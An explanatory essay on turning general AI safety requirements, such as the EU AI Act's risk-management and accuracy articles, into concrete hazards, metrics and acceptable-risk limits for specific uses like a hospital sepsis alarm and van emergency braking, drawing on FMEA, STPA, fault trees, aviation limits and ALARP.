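# Applying general AI safety requirements to each identified risk in a specific use case

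## What the general requirements ask and why they need a use case

Public rules for artificial intelligence (AI) state most of their safety requirements in general terms: a system should be accurate and robust, and have a backup that takes over when it fails. The European Union's AI Act applies one set of such requirements to every system it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, these include software that sorts CVs, software that scores exams, credit scoring and AI components for robot-assisted surgery. To build or test any of these systems for accuracy, an engineer first has to know which errors would hurt somebody, how badly and how often, and the answers depend on the use.

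A use case is one system doing one task for particular people in a stated setting. A program that estimates whether a hospital patient has sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection, is not a use case by itself. Using it to alert the night nurses on a surgical ward is one use case. Using it to help researchers select old records for a study is another, in which a missed case leaves a record out of the study but harms no patient.

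### From hazard to residual risk

The terms "hazard" and "risk" come from product safety. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. On the ward, one hazard is that a patient develops sepsis and the system raises no alarm. A risk is the possible harm itself, here death or lasting organ damage, together with its severity and likelihood. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, also builds risk from severity and likelihood. The two terms are kept separate because a missed warning does not always end in harm, since a doctor may spot the patient anyway. A hospital can therefore reduce how often patients are harmed by missed warnings without changing how often the system misses a case.

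A safety requirement is a testable statement of what must hold for a risk to be acceptable. A control is a measure that makes the requirement hold, such as a filter, a second reader or a limit on use. Residual risk is whatever remains when all the controls are in place. Safety engineers usually write these things down as a table with one row per hazard, and add two columns, one for the evidence that the requirement holds and one for the person who answers for it. With invented figures, a row for the surgical ward might look like this:

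| Hazard | Safety requirement | Control | Evidence | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient on the ward develops sepsis and the system raises no alarm | Staff recognise at least 95 of every 100 sepsis cases within an hour of the first recorded signs | Nurses carry out the ordinary sepsis check at every observation round, whether or not the system has raised an alarm | Six months of ward records, in which reviewers compare the time of the first signs with the time of recognition | The ward's lead doctor for sepsis |

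The residual risk in this row is the harm to the patients, up to five in every hundred, whom staff recognise late or not at all. Somebody has to decide that this is tolerable, and how a hospital chooses 95 rather than 90 or 99 is a separate question. The requirement applies to the whole ward, not only the program, so a mediocre program with a dependable nursing check may satisfy it, while a better program may not if the nurses have dropped the check.

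False alarms need their own row because they lead to different harms, such as needless antibiotics and nurses who stop responding to alerts. These harms call for a different requirement and probably a different owner.

### Why "accurate" means little by itself

As a general requirement, accuracy means that the system's outputs are correct often enough for their purpose. Robustness means that the system keeps its required performance when inputs or conditions vary, or when someone attacks it. A fallback is what takes over when the system's output is wrong or uncertain, or when the system is unavailable. Only a specific use case can determine how often outputs must be correct, which variations the system must handle, how soon the fallback must take over, and who or what it is.

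The gap is easiest to see with accuracy, because a familiar measure, overall accuracy (the share of all outputs that are correct), can mislead badly. Suppose that 10,000 patients pass through the hospital and 100 of them have sepsis. A program that never raises an alarm misses all 100, but its overall accuracy is 99% because it is right about the other 9,900.

The failure shows up in two other measures, recall and precision. Recall is the share of patients with sepsis for whom the system raises an alarm. Precision is the share of alarms that are for patients who have sepsis. The table compares the silent program with two hypothetical programs, a sensitive one that raises many alarms and a selective one that raises few.

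| | Silent program | Sensitive program | Selective program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases detected | 0 | 80 | 60 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| False alarms | 0 | 400 | 40 |
| Correct silences | 9,900 | 9,500 | 9,860 |
| Overall accuracy | 99.0% | 95.8% | 99.2% |
| Recall | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Precision | undefined (no alarms) | 16.7% | 60% |

The sensitive program has the lowest overall accuracy, lower even than a program that does nothing, but it finds the most patients. It finds 20 more than the selective program and raises 360 more false alarms, or 18 for each extra patient. The hospital should prefer the sensitive program if it thinks one missed patient is worse than 18 needless bedside checks, and the selective one if its nurses are so stretched that those checks would do more damage than the miss. The choice depends on what happens to patients and nurses after each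 kind of error, so no measure computed from the table can settle it.

Accuracy and precision also depend on the setting. Suppose the sensitive program is used in an intensive care unit where 1,000 of 10,000 patients have sepsis, and it still detects 80% of cases and raises an alarm for about 4% of the other patients. It would then produce 800 true alarms and about 364 false ones. Its precision would rise from roughly 17% to 69% with no change to its code, while the silent program's overall accuracy would drop from 99% to 90%. A buyer can therefore learn very little from an accuracy or precision figure without knowing where it was measured.

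### The European checklist of 2019 and 2020

The European Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018, and the group published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in April 2019. The third chapter included a pilot checklist with the heading "Fallback plan and general safety". The Commission tested the list from June to December 2019, and the group collected comments through fifty in-depth interviews with companies and two public questionnaires. The group published the resulting list, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, in July 2020.

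The second of ALTAI's seven requirements, technical robustness and safety, is the relevant one here. It includes a block of questions on general safety, one on accuracy, and one on reliability, fallback plans and reproducibility. The first general safety question is whether the organisation has defined risks, risk metrics and risk levels "in each specific use case". With that phrase, the group concedes that a general list cannot define these itself. But ALTAI gives no method for finding the risks and does not match metrics to them. A hospital could answer yes to the question after writing down "risk: wrong output; metric: overall accuracy; level: medium".

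The other general safety questions also leave decisions to the reader. The group asks about threats to the system, their possible consequences and the likelihood of misuse. It wants the organisation to define how critical each consequence is, but supplies no scale. It also asks whether testing matches the "appropriate levels of stability and reliability". The team on the surgical ward has to decide what those levels are, which might mean an alarm service that never goes down for more than ten minutes, or one that behaves the same way for patients on dialysis as for other patients.

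The group also asks about fault tolerance and suggests a duplicate or parallel system, "AI-based or 'conventional'". The two options protect against different hazards. A duplicate of the sepsis program keeps alarms coming when a server crashes, but it won't help a patient the program misses because of a gap in its training data, since the copy has the same gap. A conventional check by a nurse may catch that patient. The last question in the block is whether the organisation can tell when a change to the system merits a fresh review. The team must decide how large a change counts. It would also do well to consider changes outside the system, because a new blood analyser on the ward can disrupt the program's inputs even if the program is unchanged.

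The group first asks whether low accuracy could have critical or damaging consequences. For a sepsis alarm it plainly could, but the question does not distinguish low recall from low precision. The group then asks whether the data are up to date, complete and representative of the environment in which the system will operate, which presupposes that someone has described that environment. It also asks about systems whose operation undermines the data they rely on. On the ward, for example, an alarm prompts early antibiotics, the patient never develops full sepsis, and the hospital's records then list the alarm as false. A team that retrains the program on those records trains it not to raise the alarm in the cases where the alarm helped.

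In a footnote, the group warns that accuracy is only one metric and may not suit the application, and it recommends watching false positives, false negatives and the F1 score. F1 combines precision and recall in one number, equal to 2 × true alarms ÷ (2 × true alarms + false alarms + misses). The silent program scores 0, the sensitive one about 0.28 and the selective one 0.60, so F1 exposes the silent program. But the formula gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight, so it ranks the selective program first even for a hospital that would accept 18 false alarms to find one more patient. The footnote's advice is sound, but somebody still has to compare the harms of misses and false alarms before choosing the metric.

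The fallback questions are the most demanding on paper. The group wants "tested failsafe fallback plans" for errors of any origin, with procedures to trigger them, and a proper way of handling outputs in which the system has low confidence. On the ward, the trigger is the difficult part. A crashed server is obvious, but a patient whose sepsis the program has missed looks the same on the nurse's screen as a healthy one, so no one knows to start the fallback. A low-confidence rule helps only if the program's wrong outputs also have low confidence, and the team still has to set the cut-off and name the person who receives the doubtful cases. More usefully, the group notes in another footnote that performance metrics are an abstraction of actual behaviour, and that a supervisory mechanism can check that the system works as intended by monitoring quantities specific to the application. For the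 ward, a simple one would be the weekly number of sepsis diagnoses with no earlier alarm.

The group had good reason to leave all this blank. It offered ALTAI as a self-assessment tool for flexible use, told organisations to add elements for their own sector, and did not guarantee that users would meet the seven requirements. Any single number in such a list would be wrong for most readers. The weakness is that a completed checklist looks like evidence. The owner of the silent program, which is 99% accurate, could truthfully tick the boxes for monitoring its accuracy, documenting it and communicating it to users.

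### What Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act require

The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, turns much the same material into legal duties. It places them mainly on the provider, the organisation that puts a high-risk system on the market or into service under its own name. Article 9 covers risk management, and Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

*Article 9*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It must estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse, evaluate further risks that emerge from monitoring after the sale, and adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures against the risks it has identified. It must first remove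 or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then add controls for those it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers (the organisations that use the system) information and, where appropriate, training.

Four details of Article 9 bear directly on the table of hazards:

- The residual risk must be acceptable for each hazard and also for the system as a whole. Thirty rows that each look tolerable may add up to something that is not.
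- The provider must consider how its measures interact. Setting the sepsis program to raise more alarms cuts the number of misses and increases the number of false alarms, so a control in one row can spoil another.
- Before the system goes on the market, the provider must test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. A provider that could choose the metric after the test could always choose the flattering one.
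- The article concerns only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. A chronic shortage of night nurses may make a missed warning far deadlier, but it probably falls outside the provider's duty, and the hospital is left to deal with it.

Article 15 is vaguer. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare its accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and it must withstand outsiders who try to alter its behaviour, for instance by tampering with the training data. Robustness may come from technical redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans", so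 a fallback is one way to make a system robust but is not required in every case.

Article 8 links Articles 9 and 15. Its text, which appears with the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires providers to meet the requirements in light of the system's intended purpose and to take the Article 9 process into account. What counts as "appropriate" under Article 15 therefore depends on the risks that the provider found under Article 9. Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect the declared accuracy and, when appropriate, to describe performance for specific groups of people.

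Article 14 requires that human overseers can, as appropriate, interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. In a safe state, the hazard can no longer cause harm. A stopped vehicle is often in a safe state. A switched-off sepsis program is in one only if the nurses are still doing their own checks, because otherwise every case of sepsis on the ward would go without a warning.

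*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity. The engineering guide *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* says that the Act does not clearly define these terms. These complaints are reasonable, since a provider cannot know in advance whether an authority will find 80% recall "appropriate". But a clearer definition would not have told the provider what recall is required, because Article 15 covers both exam scoring and surgical robots, and the right figure depends on the use.

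### Dates and standards

Neither article applies yet. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk requirements by adopting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to its recitals, delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for supervision and assessment made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, as recorded in FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

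The *Article 15* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the new dates, which depend on the kind of system. The requirements start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and exam scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the EU product laws in Annex I. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, also has the Act taking full effect in 2028.

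Harmonised standards, which CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request, are supposed to turn the legal wording into technical specifications. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, once the Official Journal publishes a reference to a standard, a system that complies with it has a presumption of conformity, and an authority that disagrees has to disprove conformity. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, accuracy and robustness.

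One of the main standards, EN 18286 on quality management, was complete by December 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's reference in the Official Journal to 14 October. EN 18286 deals with how a company organises its governance, documentation and control over the life cycle. The standards closest to Articles 9 and 15 are further behind.

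| Subject | Document | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published, with its reference in the Official Journal |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft, out for comment since May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft, out for comment since May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft, out for comment since May 2026 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Separate project, begun August 2026 |
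| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Separate project, begun August 2026 |

Work on the accuracy and robustness standards seems to have started over. *AI trustworthiness framework*, the catalogue of the German standards institute DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the accuracy project, and DIN gives the same date for robustness. An older joint draft still has both words in its title, but DIN's abstract for it now describes a standard on transparency, which suggests that the committee has moved accuracy and robustness out of that draft. On 27 November the European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness in how the standards bodies work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

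Even when finished, the standards will not set an acceptable level of risk. The draft on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes the planned accuracy standard as not specific to any sector. Galisai (2026), in a white paper on European AI standards, supports this approach, arguing that general standards should set the process and the form of the evidence, and that separate profiles for each sector should set the thresholds. For a sepsis alarm, such a profile would have to state how many missed patients are too many, and over what period and on which wards to count them.

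## Finding and describing the risks of one use

A hospital that uses a program to detect sepsis has to list missed patients as a risk before it can decide how many are too many. That risk is easy to think of because the program is meant to catch sepsis. Other hazards arise from how a system interacts with the people and machines around it, and a team is unlikely to find those without a method.

One example of a specific use is a fleet of delivery vans with automatic emergency braking. A camera films the road, a learned detector detects pedestrians, and a simple controller applies the brakes when the detector signals that someone is ahead. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) tests almost the same arrangement in a driving simulator.

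### Drawing the boundary

The team first writes down what the use is. An invented description of the vans might read:

| Part of the description | For the vans |
|---|---|
| Task | Brake when a person is in the van's way and the driver has not reacted |
| Users | The drivers, and the depot manager who chooses the settings |
| People affected | Pedestrians, cyclists, and people in the van and in the vehicles behind it |
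| Operating domain | Town streets up to 50 km/h, day and night, in rain but not in dense fog |
| Foreseeable misuse | A driver reads phone messages because the van "brakes by itself" |
| Downstream of an output | A reported pedestrian triggers hard braking, and the driver and the traffic behind react to it |

The idea of an operating domain, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work, comes from automated driving. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits, extends it to AI in general and divides it into five headings: the field of application, the people involved (including those who label the data and those the model makes judgements about), the points at which harm can enter (from sensor to user interface), legally protected characteristics such as age and disability, and assets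 such as data and money. The team has to consider every heading, even one that looks harmless. For the vans, someone considering disability might ask whether the detector recognises a person in a wheelchair.

Bennaceur and colleagues express the role of the domain as D, S ⊨ R, which means that, given assumptions D about the surroundings, a system that behaves as S describes satisfies requirement R. In simulation, they varied the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction of crossing. The vehicle did not always brake properly for children who looked small, for people crossing from left to right, or in bad weather. They count such a failure against the system only if the scene lies inside the operating domain. They take a failure in extreme fog as evidence that the domain was badly stated. The rule is sensible, but a supplier could abuse it by shrinking the domain until it excludes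 every failure. A van can still run into fog halfway through its round, so excluding fog from the domain helps only to the extent that something stops the driver from relying on the system in fog.

A boundary that is too tight can also cause analysts to miss serious risks. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) ran two risk workshops for a London service that manages patients on the blood thinner warfarin. Participants in both workshops worked from a diagram of the steps under the service's own control. Earlier investigations and interviews had strongly indicated that the worst risks arose when patients moved between this service and others, such as their family doctors, but the risks listed in both workshops largely left these out. Potts and colleagues recommend recording issues that seem out of scope and regularly reviewing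 whether the scope should change.

### Four ways of finding hazards

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the team takes one quantity at a time, applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "late" to it, and asks what could cause each deviation and what would follow. For the van's braking force, "no" describes a van that fails to brake and hits a pedestrian, and "more" describes one that brakes so hard that the car behind hits it. The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) is a quicker, related method that uses prompts and "what if" questions instead of systematically combining quantities with guide words.

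Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system or the steps of a process. The team lists the ways each one can fail, along with each failure's effect, cause and existing means of detection. It then scores each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number, which it uses to decide what to fix first.

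A fault tree runs in the opposite direction. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed it in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. The analyst puts one unwanted event at the top and works down through its causes, joining them with AND and OR, until the causes are too basic to divide. If the top event is "van hits a pedestrian in its path", the tree might be:

brakes fail OR (driver does not react AND (detector misses the pedestrian OR controller sends no command))

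The analyst then looks for the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of causes that are enough to cause the event. Here, brake failure is enough alone, while a missed detection causes the event only if the driver is also inattentive. Drivers who trust the system may watch the road less, and unless the analyst adds this effect, the tree can make the driver look like a more reliable second barrier than they are.

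Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control, so it can find accidents that happen even when no part fails. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) describes four steps. First, the team names the losses it wants to avoid and the hazards that lead to them. Next, it draws a diagram of who or what controls what, and the feedback each controller receives. Then it asks whether harm could follow if any control action is missing, wrong or badly timed. Last, it works out how each unsafe action could come about, for example because a controller misunderstands the situation.

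### FMEA and STPA on the same van

Suppose one team applies FMEA to a van's camera, detector, controller and brakes, and another applies STPA to the same van, counting the driver and the depot manager as controllers.

| Finding | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Mud covers the camera and the detector reports nobody | Yes, as a camera failure | Yes, as missing feedback |
| Damp in a connector freezes the picture, so the detector keeps seeing an empty road | Yes, when the team reaches the connector | Only if the team follows the feedback path down to single parts |
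| The van brakes for a child, the startled driver touches the accelerator, and the controller gives way to the driver by design | Probably not, since every part works | Yes, as braking that stops too soon |
| After complaints about needless braking, the depot manager turns down the sensitivity on every van | No, since the manager is not a part | Yes, as a wrong control action |

A good FMEA team might still think of the accelerator, but the form does not lead it there.

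Rismani and colleagues found a similar difference when they applied both methods to an image generator for artists. For the stage where developers filter the training data, FMEA produced 22 failure modes and STPA 22 unsafe control actions. Both lists included faulty filters, such as a filter for non-English text that also removes new English words used by particular social groups. Only STPA identified the possibility that the responsible-AI team sends its filtering requirements to the product team too late. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours. The same author led both, so ideas from one could have carried over to the other and made the lists more alike. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which builds on this comparison, also credits STPA with catching hazards that come from a company's internal processes and from how a model is integrated into a product.

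In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students analyse software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision warnings. The students found more distinct safety requirements with STPA than with fault trees or FMEA, but STPA took longer. They did not find any of the methods significantly easier to use. The experiment counted requirements without weighing their importance, and experienced engineers may work differently.

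Khlaaf goes further and calls FMEA and fault trees unsuitable for AI. Hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, whereas software failures come from the design and persist until somebody changes it. This is a strong objection to FMEA's likelihood score, since a pedestrian detector has no wear-out rate to measure. It is a weaker objection to using FMEA to list failures, because FMEA did identify the filter that deletes new words, which is the kind of design fault Khlaaf has in mind.

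*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) also points out that the scores behind the priority number are only ranks, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. For example, a failure with a severity of 3 and two other scores of 8 gets 192, and so does one with a severity of 8 and other scores of 3 and 8. If the severity of each rises by one point, the milder failure gets 256 and the graver one only 216. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) has a smaller version of this problem, because it multiplies likelihood and impact, each scored from 1 to 5. An almost certain nuisance and a rare catastrophe both score 5. "Rare" covers everything below 5%, so a one-in-thirty chance of a death gets the same score as a one-in-a-million chance.

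### When a missed pedestrian is a hazard

A model error is an output that is wrong about the world. Whether it creates a hazard depends on what the rest of the system does with the output and on where people are. If the detector misses a man on the pavement walking away from the road, the van drives past him as it would have anyway, but if it misses him in the van's path, the controller does not brake. A test that counts misses gives both errors the same weight.

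*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) includes a real street scene with nine objects. The detector finds five and misses four, with no false detections, so its recall is 56% and its precision is 100%. Recall would be the same whichever four objects it missed, but two of the missed objects are safety-critical, and one of those is a cyclist. The paper's own metric gives the scene a score of zero because a collision with the cyclist would probably be fatal. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) similarly argues that tests should concentrate on pedestrians close to the vehicle, and that missing one in a distant crowd matters less.

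A missed pedestrian on the pavement can still be a hazard, because people step off it. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres a second), the van needs roughly 21 metres to stop if the system takes half a second to react and the brakes then slow the van by 7 metres per second every second. A van that does not brake covers those 21 metres in about 1.5 seconds, during which a pedestrian walks about 2 metres and a running child covers about 4.5. So at the last moment when braking could still prevent a collision, a missed adult within about 2 metres of the van's path or a missed child within about 4.5 metres is a hazard, even if they are still on the pavement. At lower speeds the van stops in a shorter distance, so the hazardous strip of pavement is narrower.

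The risk also depends on how a detector's misses are spread over time. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers the hazard of a stopped car ahead, where a detector feeds a tracker that follows objects from one camera frame to the next. The tracker drops the car after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. By that rule, the tracker never drops the car if the detector misses every second frame. A detector that works perfectly for an hour and then misses fourteen frames in a row leads to a crash, even though its recall is far higher.

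Hazards can also arise without any model error, as when the detector correctly reports the child but the startled driver touches the accelerator.

### Rewriting a vague entry

Risk lists for AI systems often contain the line "the model may be inaccurate". It gives nobody anything to do except make the model better in general. One of the questions in the UK toolkit asks who is affected by the system's output and how, and pressing that question turns the line into something like this:

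| | Vague entry | Identified risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The model may be inaccurate | A child steps into the road within the van's stopping distance and the van does not brake |
| Cause | None given | The training data contain few small pedestrians in rain or poor light |
| Consequence | "Errors" | The van hits the child at close to full speed |
| Severity | "Medium" | Death or lasting injury |
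| Exposure | None given | About eight such encounters a year across the fleet |

Exposure is how often people are in a situation where the error could hurt them. The figure of about eight encounters a year comes from invented numbers. Forty vans each pass a primary school twice a day on 190 school days, which makes 15,200 passes a year, and a child steps out at close range once in every 2,000 passes. Somebody can test each of those numbers by watching the road outside the school, without examining the model. The team must keep exposure separate from how often the detector fails in such an encounter.

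The rewritten entry also suggests different remedies. The supplier can collect more pictures of children in the rain, and the depot can reroute the vans at half past three or have them drive past the school at 20 km/h. Needless braking in front of a following lorry is also an "inaccuracy", but it needs its own entry, like the false alarms on the ward.

### Uses or capabilities

All this assumes that someone can describe the use. The provider of a general-purpose model often cannot, because the same model may draft letters in one office and write software in another. Khlaaf argues that such a model has too many possible applications to be assessed in the abstract, so each intended application needs its own assessment. Aviation authorities likewise certify particular aircraft designs, not vehicles in general.

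AI companies have mostly relied instead on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in fields such as biological weapons or cyberattack that trigger extra safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives reasons to doubt that this is enough. A capability test shows that harm is possible, but usually leaves out the circumstances that determine how likely or severe it is, such as who would attack and with what means. Such tests may also miss discrimination and other harms to fundamental rights. The paper also finds that many company frameworks published in 2025 are less systematic about the setting in which people use a model than about its capabilities.

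The same authors make much of the opposing case. A general-purpose model's abilities depend on its instructions, connected tools and surrounding systems, so they hold that providers must look beyond intended uses, and methods for anticipating misuse remain immature. The European Commission's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models accordingly treats capabilities and propensities (what a model tends to do) as sources of risk in their own right, alongside the context of use.

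The risks of a robot that follows spoken instructions are hard to identify even when its user is not malicious. In *ARGOS*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that such a robot has no finite list of functions to analyse. In their example, a robot is carrying hot soup when a child runs across its path. An emergency stop avoids the collision but spills the soup over the child. An analyst who studied "carry soup" and "avoid people" separately could approve both. The researchers' program breaks an instruction into its elements, attaches physical properties to each (hot, liquid, unpredictable) and uses a language model to work out how these might combine. It produced 365 hazard scenarios from 48 starting scenes, and human raters and another language model rated them above scenarios from simpler prompting. Nobody compared the scenarios with real accidents. The properties come from a rule base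 written by experts, so the program cannot take account of any property they left out.

Much of the dispute depends on who controls the use. The van operator decides where the vans go and which software they run, so a stated operating domain limits what happens, and listing the detector's capabilities would add little. A company that sells open access to a capable model can prohibit designing pathogens in its terms, but the person it most needs to stop will ignore them. For that company, a dangerous capability belongs on the list even if it appears in no intended use. The other entries are still needed, because a model that passes every test for weapons knowledge may give a benefits claimant the wrong deadline, and only someone who knows about the benefits office will think to check for that.

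### Risks that nobody listed

A team's list of risks will have gaps however it draws the boundary, and a few studies have measured these gaps. In the warfarin service, five staff spent two hours on SWIFT and found 61 risks. Another five from the same professions spent six hours on a healthcare version of FMEA and found 72. Fewer than half the risks on either list had even a partial match on the other. None of the 12 risks that the FMEA group rated most serious had a full match on the SWIFT list.

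Potts and colleagues used the overlap to estimate how many risks there were in all. Biologists count the fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. With lists of 61 and 72 risks and m risks in common, the formula is:

total ≈ (61 + 1) × (72 + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

If partial matches count as half, m is about 23 and the total is about 190. The two lists together contain roughly 110 different risks, which leaves about 80 that neither group found.

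The estimate is rough. The formula assumes that the groups worked independently and that every risk is equally easy to spot, but the groups shared a diagram and facilitators, and some risks are obvious to anyone. This increases the overlap and makes the total look too small. Strict judgements about what counts as a match would make it look too large, and the two researchers who did the matching agreed only moderately at first. The formula also cannot account for risks that the shared diagram left out. Neither workshop mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, even though the service takes blood samples.

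*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) also suggests comparing an analysis with the hazards that people report over a system's life. Shebl and colleagues had made a similar comparison for two hospital teams that used FMEA on the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams had foreseen the type of incident in 13 of the 22 relevant incidents reported over three years. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. Incident reports are also incomplete, because staff report only what they notice and choose to write down.

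General catalogues of AI risk are no more complete. *The AI risk repository* (2024) sorts the risks in existing frameworks into 24 subdomains and finds that each framework covers between one and 20 of them, with an average of eight. The 2026 version of the repository draws on 74 frameworks, but *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) says that it maps the risks without showing how to measure any one of them. After a team has made its own list, it can use such a catalogue to look for risks it forgot. Ziosi and colleagues repeat a warning that taxonomies can give a false sense of completeness, and add that public incident databases may favour events that attract attention over the most frequent or severe ones.

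*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that extending STPA to cover the development of a learned model finds hazards that the ordinary version misses, but makes the analysis slower and more complex. Potts and colleagues recommend using several methods and adding evidence from past incidents.

The van operator can also record, after each collision, near miss or needless emergency stop, whether the list had described it. If nine in 22 were not on the list, as in the antibiotic study, the team has more risks to find. Meanwhile, some controls reduce harm even from causes nobody has identified. A van that passes the school at 20 km/h does less harm whether the cause is an undetected child, a startled driver or something missing from the list.

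## Deciding how much failure is acceptable for each risk

The surgical ward required staff to recognise at least 95 of every 100 sepsis cases within an hour, so the hospital accepted up to five late or missed cases per 100. This is a limit, the amount of failure people will accept in actual use. A threshold is the pass mark for a test, set before the test is run. A system can meet its threshold and still exceed its limit if the test is too short or its cases are easier than those on the ward.

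### Fixed limits by severity

Civil aviation sets each limit on failure by how bad the outcome would be. The scale is in *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
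| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

From "minor" upwards, the limit becomes a hundred times stricter with each class. The last figure goes back to British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of these came from the aircraft's systems, so they wanted fewer than one such accident per 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check this was impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 ways for its systems to fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share:

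1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion

The number is therefore based on a rough estimate and a guessed round figure. An aircraft with 1,000 such failure conditions could meet the limit for each one and still exceed the intended total tenfold. The FAA keeps the figures because aircraft designed using them and the related rules have had an acceptable record in service.

The aviation scale is hard to apply to a hospital ward. A missed sepsis case can kill one patient, which would make it "hazardous", with a limit of 1 in 10 million per hour. A ward open day and night would then be allowed only one missed case about every 1,100 years. No hospital could meet that limit, and a program that misses 20 cases in 100 may still leave patients better off than no program. The aviation limits mostly concern failures that endanger an otherwise safe aircraft, whereas a sepsis patient is in danger before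 the program does anything.

Aviation rates assistance systems by how serious it would be to lose the assistance. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) discusses a system that warns pilots about no-entry signs while they taxi. The pilots also watch for the signs themselves, so losing the warning counts as minor. A hospital could rate a sepsis program's failure to alert in the same way while its nurses do their own checks, but it would have to change the rating if they stopped.

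### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law instead requires the person responsible to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), quotes the test from a 1949 court judgment. An employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it, and must act unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Spending £1 million to save five staff from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

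Usually nobody calculates anything, because inspectors compare the employer's controls with recognised good practice. A new technology may have no such practice, and then the employer has to do the weighing.

The safety consultancy Risktec gives the limits commonly used in hazardous industries. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is intolerable. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, and a risk in between is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) first adopted the 1 in 1,000 limit because it was roughly the risk that high-risk groups already tolerated.

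The delivery vans show how the weighing works. In the invented figures used earlier, a child steps out within a van's stopping distance about eight times a year across the fleet. Suppose that the driver and the automatic braking both fail in one of every 50 such encounters, and that half of the resulting collisions are fatal:

8 × 1/50 × 1/2 = 0.08 deaths a year

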